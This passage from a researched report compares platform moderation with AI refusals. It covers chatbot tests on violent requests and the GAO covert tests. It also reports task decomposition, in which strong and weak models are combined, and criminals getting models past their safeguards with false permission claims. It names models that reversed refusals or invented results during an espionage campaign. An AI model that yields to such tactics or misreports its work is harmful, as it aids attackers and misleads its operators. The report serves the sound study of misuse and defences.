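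Delay reduces the total audience only if people lose interest before the message arrives. About 80% of the images in the real data circulated for no more than two days. When the researchers based the model's timing on how quickly people had posted real images, a message in India reached 60% of users in 200 minutes, even with the five-chat limit. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users. A rumour that lasted two days would therefore reach most of the Indian network but probably far less of the Indonesian one. The simulation covers only public groups, though, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

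A tighter limit can also make a message die out. Suppose people forward a joke to five chats with 20 readers each, and 2% of readers pass it on. Each person who forwards it leads 5 × 20 × 0.02 = 2 more people to do the same, so the joke keeps spreading. If each person can forward it to only one chat, that number falls to 0.4 and the joke soon dies out. But if 10% of readers pass on an alarming rumour, each person still leads 1 × 20 × 0.1 = 2 others to forward it through a single chat. Limits of this kind therefore work worst on the most contagious messages, as the simulations also suggest.

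WhatsApp's forwarding limit also applies to harmless messages. The company acknowledged that people forward useful information, jokes and prayers, and that they had used forwarding to organise public support for health workers. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggested temporarily restricting forwarding only for suspicious users and content, especially during elections. WhatsApp would then need a way to identify such users and content without reading messages.

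### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos claiming that the earth is flat. It said the change would affect less than 1% of its content. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them through search or see them recommended if they subscribed to the channel that posted them.

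Unlike a forwarding limit, this change requires someone to judge the content. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, outside evaluators rate videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video. Doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube trains software on these ratings to find similar videos.

By autumn 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes and reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching this material when it was recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure covers only viewing that came from those recommendations. If a channel had received half its viewing time from them and kept the rest, a 70% fall in the recommended half would have reduced its total by 35%.

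*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), an independent audit of more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, also found a decline. The proportion that led to conspiracy videos began falling in April 2019 and reached a low of 3% around June. The audit doesn't confirm YouTube's 70% figure, because it counted recommendations and YouTube counted viewing time.

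Mistakes in this system harm creators. A video that complies with the rules can lose much of its audience because software has classified it as too close to breaking them. YouTube presents the policy as a balance between free speech and responsibility. Demotion is milder than deletion, but creators may find it harder to notice and challenge.

### Do people find ways around design changes?

Some design changes do work better. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) examined whether people shared conspiracy videos elsewhere in the eight months around YouTube's announcement that it would demote them. Sharing of the videos that YouTube had stopped recommending fell on both Twitter and Reddit, but sharing of videos from a wider set of conspiracy-oriented channels rose significantly on Reddit. The study suggests that people may have turned to less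 overtly harmful conspiracy videos, much as antivaccine pages on Facebook moved towards topics that were harder to prohibit. It compares sharing before and after the announcement, so other events could also have contributed.

People may also leave a service if a new design makes it less appealing. Iyer reports that participants with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, but participants without reshares didn't significantly increase their use of other platforms. A company that switched to a chronological feed might send some of its users to another service's recommendations.

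A design change can still close routes that removals leave open. If moderators delete one WhatsApp group, its members can start another, but a forwarding limit applies across the whole service, including in any new group. People can get around the limit only by copying the message, sending it repeatedly or using another service, all of which take more effort than using the forward button.

The published effects of design changes and removals can't be compared directly, because the studies measured different material and different people. Removing the core members of hate organisations from Facebook reduced the hateful content their audience saw by about 10%. Removing reshares reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also eliminated more than half of the political news. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar users to a removal policy, a design change or both, then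 count how much harmful and useful content each group saw. The 70% reduction that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues achieved came from combining the two approaches, since fact-checkers' judgements determined which sources to hide and the feed then stopped showing them.

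## How far does the comparison between platforms and AI services hold?

The comparison between platforms and AI services holds best when people piece together something harmful from many answers that look harmless, or when they switch to another service after one refuses them. It is weakest when a single answer is dangerous in itself, because an AI company can block that answer before anyone receives it.

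### The argument by analogy

Broniatowski and Simons, two of the researchers behind the Facebook vaccine study, propose engineering standards for "large social and AI systems" alike. In *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures* (2026), they argue that independent inspectors should examine a system's design before it causes a disaster. Their evidence comes from Facebook and Twitter, so applying it to AI requires an argument by analogy:

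1. A moderator, filter or model that judges one item has little to go on beyond that item.
2. Whether an item causes harm often depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what they combine it with.
3. The structure of a service determines which items people can combine and how far each one travels.
4. A rule about single items therefore can't prevent the harm by itself.

People who work on platforms and people who work on AI services both accept that judging single items is not enough. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek urges lawmakers to stop concentrating on individual errors and to regulate the decisions platforms make "upstream of any individual case". In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes focusing on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

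*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives an imaginary example of harm caused by a combination of lawful steps. A cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. A reviewer who checked any one of these steps would correctly find nothing wrong.

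The claim about structure is weaker for AI than for platforms. On Facebook, people combine and spread posts within the service. A chatbot user can combine ten answers in a document outside the service, where the company's design has no effect. The company still decides how many requests a person can make, whether it links those requests to one account and which tools the model can use. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, for example, Anthropic found that the tool could increase spam. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company developed new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

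The four ways around a rule have these counterparts in AI:

| Way around the rule | On a platform | In an AI service | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Several posts together reveal a woman's routine | A user divides a harmful task into harmless-looking requests | Close, though the user can combine the answers elsewhere |
| Another route | A claim deleted from a page reappears in a linked group | A request refused in one product succeeds in another that uses the same model | Close |
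| Amplification | Ranking spreads a provocative post that breaks no rule | A feature publishes the model's output to an audience | Absent from private chats |
| Displacement | A closed group moves to a messaging app | A user switches to another company's model or an open-weight one | Close |

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that people who misuse its models typically also use websites and social media accounts, and sometimes other companies' models. A refusal can therefore deny them one tool without stopping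 the operation.

### The information a model lacks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers can't prevent misuse through the model alone, because a malicious user can leave out the information the model would need to recognise the misuse.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text looks like ordinary office email, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most questions a bioweapon developer would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

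If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer who relies on the model alone to prevent misuse will end up with one that helps some people who intend harm and refuses others who don't. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the model's output. An email scanner, for example, can block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

To support the propaganda example, they cite a finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Jennifer Allen and colleagues found a similar gap on Facebook, mostly because more people saw the true but misleading stories. The gap shows how much harm permitted content can do once a platform spreads it, but it doesn't show that an accurate summary is more dangerous than a false one.

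Models have also become much more capable since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor considered the added risk from open-weight models low for finding software vulnerabilities. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. Rescorla nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion, that safeguards are "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts, but sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, so governments must also deal with the effects of misuse. Greater capability doesn't solve the information problem either, because a model can't inspect an attachment that nobody shows it.

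### Giving the model more context

A company can supply some of the missing information. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a later request raises a serious concern. OpenAI reports that in deliberately difficult tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still failed. When OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, they covered only these two dangers, and the company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

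Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this answer when they noted that an account with hundreds of requests is much easier to judge than a single request. The service around the model stores that history and links it to the account. If someone reaches the same model through an API that provides no history, the model must again judge each request alone. Adding context therefore changes the deployment architecture, and its success would support the comparison.

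Users can also lie about their circumstances. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer context from the request, so users can easily fake that context. It proposes verifying facts outside the conversation, such as a user's identity or institution. Memory also creates risks. In the insurance example, the chatbot harmed the survivor because it had stored an earlier conversation.

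### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI has tried to make models depend less on guesses about intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that its o3 model refused one request but fully answered another that asked for the same information in more neutral words. Their alternative trains the model to consider whether its answer would be dangerous. During training, each answer earns a reward of

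*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A general explanation without dangerous details can still earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison, it improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about as well as refusal training on openly malicious ones. The method helps when the details make an answer dangerous, but not with the phishing email, whose text is harmless, or with a series of answers that are each general enough to be safe. Models also apply such distinctions unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that some models appeared safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of the same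 task, even after minor changes in wording.

### When refusing everyone makes sense

Some outputs are harmful whatever the user's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is true of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and consider it important that models refuse to produce it. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. They still think it is reasonable for a developer to block all nude images. So a refusal can work even when the model lacks such information, if the developer is willing to refuse harmless requests too. Users lose little when a model refuses all requests for nude images, but they would lose a great deal if it refused all requests for emails.

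Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Claude. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells it to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause harm.

A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people sending a request would misuse the answer, each causing harm *H*, and each of the others would gain a benefit *B*. If a refusal always prevents the harm, refusing everyone is better when

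*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If one person in a million would misuse the answer, the harm must be about a million times the benefit to one honest user to justify refusing. That is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not for a phishing email. If *p* is the share of users who would misuse the answer and *H* is the harm each would do, refusing prevents an expected harm of *pH* per request. If a fraction *d* of the refused misusers get equivalent help elsewhere, that falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. This weakens the case for refusing, though when the harm would be catastrophic, even a small reduction in expected harm may be enough to justify it.

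Anthropic doesn't expect refusals alone to prevent misuse. It says Claude "is not the only safeguard against misuse" and could unknowingly contribute to a disaster such as a pandemic without breaking any of its absolute rules.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is useful, so they disagree with O'Keefe less than the two papers' titles suggest. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the stricter position that claims about a component's safety are "merely technical artifice" without a context of use. That position is hard to reconcile with child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any service.

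### How AI services differ from platforms

Appel notes in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) that an AI company can moderate content before the user receives it, because its own model produces the content, while social media companies tend to moderate afterwards. By the time Facebook deletes a post, readers may have copied it into other groups, but they can't copy an answer that a model never produced. This is the best reason to expect refusals to work better than removals.

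AI can also do harm that a platform can't. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, writes that social media amplified users' content, whereas advanced AI systems "generate, decide and act". An agent that deletes a company's files causes harm without publishing anything, so studies of how posts spread are of little help in understanding that harm.

Much AI use is also private. Appel observes that social media connects users to one another, while people usually use chatbots alone. No feed shows a private answer to thousands of strangers, so the findings about Facebook's ranking don't apply to ordinary chats. They become relevant when an AI product publishes its outputs or a user posts them on social media, though an AI company can't redesign another company's feed. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that engagement probably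 depended more on the popularity of the accounts posting the material than on the use of AI to make it. Privacy also makes misuse harder to detect, because a private chat has no other members to report it, as a Facebook group does.

Harm on platforms usually depends on how many people see the content, whereas a single dangerous answer from an AI service may be enough to cause serious harm. If a platform prevents 99% of the views of a false claim, it prevents most of the harm. But if an AI company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get a dangerous answer, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one. If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, unless the user opens another account. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse every version of a request that it recognises. But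 when a single answer is dangerous, a company has more reason to limit repeated attempts as well as to improve each refusal.

### What the comparison predicts

If the comparison is sound, evidence from AI services should show four patterns:

- **Combination:** Refusals should work better against requests for a dangerous answer than against harmful tasks made up of ordinary parts. If models refuse divided tasks as reliably as direct requests, this prediction is wrong.
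- **Product design:** The same model under the same usage policy should cause different amounts of harm in products with different permissions, accounts and audiences. Similar results everywhere would suggest that the model matters more than the structure.
- **Displacement:** If a company makes refusals stricter and changes nothing else, misuse across all services should fall by less than misuse of its own model. Testing this requires data from several companies.
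- **Account history:** Checks on a user's requests together should detect misuse that checks on single requests miss, without wrongly blocking more people.

Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to answer a forbidden request by wording it cleverly, are weaker evidence for the comparison. The rule already covers the request, so better enforcement could solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks separately because they are potentially fixable, whereas someone who asks for an ordinary email doesn't need to evade any safeguard.

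## What do AI refusals stop, and what gets past them?

Refusals stop many people who openly ask for dangerous help, although some chatbots refuse far more reliably than others. Refusals work less well against users who lie about their purpose, split a harmful task into ordinary questions, or take a refused request to another model. Security researchers who recovered criminals' records of their work with AI found that most of the criminals had got the help they wanted.

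### How often do chatbots refuse an open request?

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to people who appear to be planning violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers included clues to the user's motive, such as racist remarks, in their messages.

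Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity, an AI search service, helped in all of them, and Meta AI helped in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused, at rates of 68% and 54% according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses, so in at least 8% it did so without refusing the request. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

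The ten chatbots faced the same scenarios, so the gap between Perplexity and Claude probably reflects what their developers built more than any limit of the technology. If every company had matched Claude, the test would have produced far fewer harmful answers. But Claude failed to refuse about a third of the time, with the user's motive visible in the conversation.

A more careful attacker would hide that motive, and many people have good reasons to ask for a map of a school or advice about rifles. Such information is also on the web, and the test didn't measure how much the answers would add to what an attacker could find there. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is more concerned about speed, because a user can go from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes. A refusal may therefore help most with impulsive people, who might not search for long.

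### How long does it take to get past the safeguards?

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested AI refusals together with companies' other safeguards. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators chose the four most-used AI platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each to a scenario, either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

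All four platforms responded with safeguards, such as refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained a workable plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts included the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad.

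The safeguards may have delayed the investigators by several hours, but AI still saved them time overall. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, and that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. A real attacker who lost a day to refusals could still finish well before someone working without AI.

GAO ran the test only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the companies or estimate how often an attacker would fail. It also did not compare the models with versions that had no safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the 12 hours the safeguards accounted for. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) had already concluded that no current system was immune to misuse and that safeguards needed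 continuous development.

AI companies restrict some subjects more than others. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on its newest models to limit help with biology research that might also serve weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that month, covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. ABC News reported that people in Yemen had tried to use Anthropic's model to build missiles and failed. Safeguards may have stopped them, but missiles are hard to build even with good advice.

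Most of what GAO found looks like weak enforcement, since the companies' rules covered the attack plans and the platforms recognised at least some of the requests as dangerous. A better-trained model or filter might have resisted for longer. Training is less likely to solve the problem when each request is one the company wants its model to answer.

### How harmless parts add up to a harmful whole

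People applying for remote jobs under false identities have used language models at each stage of recruitment, according to a misuse report discussed in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do, and didn't need to mention the false identities that made their applications fraudulent.

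Task decomposition gets past refusals because many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a capable model and the malicious part to a weaker model that rarely refuses, so the capable model never produces anything its developer would want to forbid.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether combining models could get past refusals. The tasks called for programs with a deliberate security flaw, of the kind an attacker might slip into publicly shared software. There were 300 tasks, made from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Anthropic's Claude 3 models nearly always refused to write such programs. Open-weight models usually agreed, but the weaker ones rarely produced a program that worked. When the researchers combined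 the two, a Claude model wrote an ordinary, secure program and the open-weight model added the flaw.

The largest gain came from pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Together they succeeded in 43% of the tasks, while Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% and Claude 3 Opus alone in none. When Llama did both parts itself, its rate rose only to 3%, so dividing the tasks barely helped without the stronger model.

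Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded in 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31% with Opus and gained nothing from the smallest Claude 3 model. The language model GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, so the exact rates are uncertain. Combining models also produced explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. For some of these tasks, the weak model generated the innocent questions, so a person didn't have to divide the task.

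#### What a stronger model adds

These models are now several generations old, and refusal training has improved a great deal. Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether dividing a task still works on models that refuse well. They measure the extra help an attacker gets, which they call misuse uplift:

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*)

Here *T* is a set of harmful tasks, *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of them an attacker completes by using the strong model, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share a weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already complete every task, the uplift is zero no matter how badly the strong model's safeguards perform.

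The benchmark therefore needed questions that strong models could answer but refused to, and that weak models got wrong. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. They compared asking directly, using four kinds of jailbreak, and dividing the task, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per task. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided the questions and combined the answers. The table gives the share of biology questions each method answered correctly, using the best of the four jailbreaks and an improved version of the division method.

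| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The results for GPT-5 fit the prediction that refusals should work better against a dangerous question than against a set of ordinary ones. OpenAI had made jailbreaks much less effective on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, but splitting the task into ordinary questions still produced a correct answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused, so an attacker had less reason to split the task.

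The multiple-choice format exaggerates the advantage of dividing the task over jailbreaking. When a jailbreak fails because the strong model refuses, the attempt counts as wrong. When the attacker divides the task, the weak model always chooses an answer, which is sometimes right by chance. If each question has four options, an attacker who guessed after every failed jailbreak on GPT-5 could have scored up to about 39% (0.187 + 0.813 × 0.25). Dividing the task would still do better, but by 12 percentage points instead of 32.

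GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the harmless-looking parts. Refusals therefore hinder a task even when it is split into parts, which is one reason the attack failed so often. But a biology student who asked the same questions would presumably have gotten the same refusals.

Training a model to answer very cautiously about one subject, such as pathogens, doesn't guarantee safe answers about another, such as diets. In a separate CCDH test on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026).

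Filters that examine one message at a time were much worse at recognising tasks split into parts than at recognising jailbreaks. The more parts the attacker used, the more each one resembled an ordinary question. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend judging a user's requests together, which is the purpose of account-level monitoring.

### Measuring what harmless answers give away

Tests of refusals usually check whether the model produced a forbidden answer. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) instead ask how much closer the attacker came to knowing something forbidden. They distinguish attackers who try to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, from those who collect permitted answers and infer the rest.

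Suppose the second attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

*L* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer has grown. If the attacker learned nothing from the model, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the leakage is zero. If the attacker starts by guessing among four options (*p*₀ = 0.25) and ends up 90% sure of the correct one, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 using natural logarithms.

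Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker confident. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the formula makes the first leak 100 times larger. The first rise lets the attacker act on the answer, while the second still leaves them with almost no idea what the answer is.

The formula compares beliefs before and after a whole series of questions, so it can detect harm even when no single answer contributed much to it. Glukhov and colleagues applied it to 744 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that automatic safety filters had flagged. They used small models to attack larger ones protected by filters. On average, splitting a question into parts leaked more information than a common jailbreak method and set off the filters less often. It also worked on a model that had been through "unlearning", a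 kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

#### Why safety costs usefulness

A company could in principle guarantee safety by capping the expected leakage of harmful information over a certain number of requests. Glukhov and colleagues call such a cap information censorship, and they derive limits on how useful a model can remain under it. In their example, a fraudster who wants to cheat elderly people asks how to gain someone's trust and how to befriend an older person. A newly hired care worker might ask the same things. If the model withholds enough to keep the fraudster ignorant, the care worker also learns little.

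The cap's burden on innocent users depends on how far their questions overlap with those of people who intend harm. It would be high for questions about earning trust, which almost everyone asks innocently, and lower for questions about advanced laboratory techniques that few people need. Verifying users' identities would also reduce the burden, because the cap need not apply to a verified care worker.

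A cap would be hard to apply because the company would have to list the knowledge it wanted to protect and estimate what each user already knew. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of requests, so an attacker with a second account would get a second allowance. The formula is more useful for comparing safeguards in tests, where researchers know the forbidden answers and can measure the attacker's beliefs.

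### What criminals' own records reveal

Attackers in laboratory studies follow a plan that researchers gave them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, examines real users who had accidentally left their AI records exposed online. It draws on prompt logs and other files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

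Talos concluded that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most users got past them without a technical trick by claiming to own the system they were attacking or to have permission to test it, which the model usually accepted without proof. Some divided the work across several sessions and files, and some wrote standing permissions into the instructions that their agents read.

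One toolkit, Hephaestus, closely resembled the laboratory version of task decomposition. Its operators used it to break into computer systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, with no human action during an attack. It divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no evidence that the models had refused.

#### Refusals that came too late or gave way

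In other cases the model had the information it needed. One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the messages were close to phishing because they told people about accounts they might not have. When the man replied that the recipients were former users of his website, the model reversed its judgement and suggested an innocent explanation for database names that contradicted his claim. The warning signs were all in the same conversation, so task decomposition can't explain this failure. A model more sceptical of such claims could have kept refusing.

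Another user asked for software to test the defences of his home network. The model helped him build it, then began to refuse as it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to use them to flood other people's systems with traffic. He already had the basic tool by then. A refusal can prevent harm only if the model detects the harmful purpose in time. The late refusals still slowed him down, because he understood little of the code and had to argue with the model over every repair.

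Models resisted more firmly when inexperienced users asked them to probe a named company's systems. They often demanded proof of permission, such as the address of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. One model agreed to make harmless checks but not to change anything on the company's systems. Users sometimes overcame this resistance just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

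#### The importance of skill

The user's existing skill largely determined how much AI helped. Unskilled users could produce malicious software that worked, but it did little and they couldn't improve it. One operator with modest abilities had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and the surviving log records no successful login. Skilled users built complex systems for breaking into computers or found multiple previously unknown vulnerabilities.

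A novice may get a poor result even with a model's help, so refusing a novice may prevent little harm. An expert who is refused is better able than a novice to divide the work, use another model or write the missing part by hand. Refusals therefore probably protect least against the people who can do the most damage.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion after studying 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that "orchestration", the ability to coordinate AI and other tools in a larger operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The two findings are partly compatible, because coordinating tools in this way is also a skill. They also cover different users, since Talos studied people who had left their files exposed and Anthropic studied people it had caught.

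Neither group includes many people who gave up, because someone who asks for a virus, is refused and closes the window leaves little for an investigator to find. Talos's evidence shows that refusals often fail against people who persist, but not how many other people the refusals deterred. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from security testers with genuine permission, so some of the apparent failures may have been legitimate work.

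### An espionage campaign built from ordinary tasks

The best-documented case of task decomposition against a commercial model is a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

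The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software kept track of the attack as a whole, so the operators never had to tell Claude what the work was for. They also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, so the case doesn't show whether dividing the tasks or lying about their identity mattered more.

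Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person reviewed the work for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic reports that the sustained attack triggered detection, after which its staff spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. Claude was valuable to the attackers because it let them work at scale, which also made them conspicuous. A group that worked slowly through many accounts might have stayed hidden for longer, but it would have lost some of the benefit of automation.

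Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes invented findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Safety training didn't cause these errors, and they will become less of an obstacle as models become more accurate. Apart from Claude, the attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, which suggests that stopping Claude would mainly have slowed them down and left them with more work, rather than deprived them of a secret technique.

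### What is a refusal worth when another model will answer?

People who meet a refusal can try another service, and sometimes they can try again on the same one. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old from ChatGPT before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. She opened a second account and kept talking to the chatbot, according to an Associated Press report cited by Security Management. The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI. The company had said it did not contact the police because her earlier violations did not show credible and imminent planning.

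Others switch models. Cisco Talos followed a Spanish-speaking user who wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade one model, which kept refusing, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. The refusals delayed him, but his agent went on to copy the database of at least one application, with records of more than 1,300 users.

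Such switching may be less common than it could be. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which companies run on their own computers, though uncensored alternatives were available. But the researchers drew many of their records from machines running those companies' own tools, so they were less likely to come across people who used only open-weight models. The hackers may have found the closed models more capable or convenient. They may also have stayed because the closed models seldom refused them, so stricter refusals could send more of them elsewhere.

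A refusal protects less when attackers have a better alternative. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success with the best closed model, 20% with an open-weight model and 5% without AI. If the closed model refuses and every attacker switches to the open-weight model, the chance falls by 10 percentage points, instead of the 25 points it would fall without that alternative. If a third of attackers go without AI and the rest switch, the average reduction is 15 points (1/3 × 25 + 2/3 × 10). An attacker who still uses the closed model for the innocent parts of the task, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, loses less than 10 points.

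The benchmark by Brown and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a refusal withholds something that weaker models can't supply. Claude models refused 1,227 of the candidate questions. The final filter then removed those that weak open-weight models could often answer, which left only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity ones. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the removals, since a model choosing at random among four options would get at least two answers right in five attempts 37% of the time. Even so, small open-weight models could apparently answer most of what the Claude models had refused. The questions came from another model, GPT-4.1, so they may not resemble what real attackers ask.

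Refusals therefore matter mainly for a small set of difficult requests, and only until open-weight models can handle them. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to repair software or prepare treatments. Repeated refusals also give the company a reason to examine the account.

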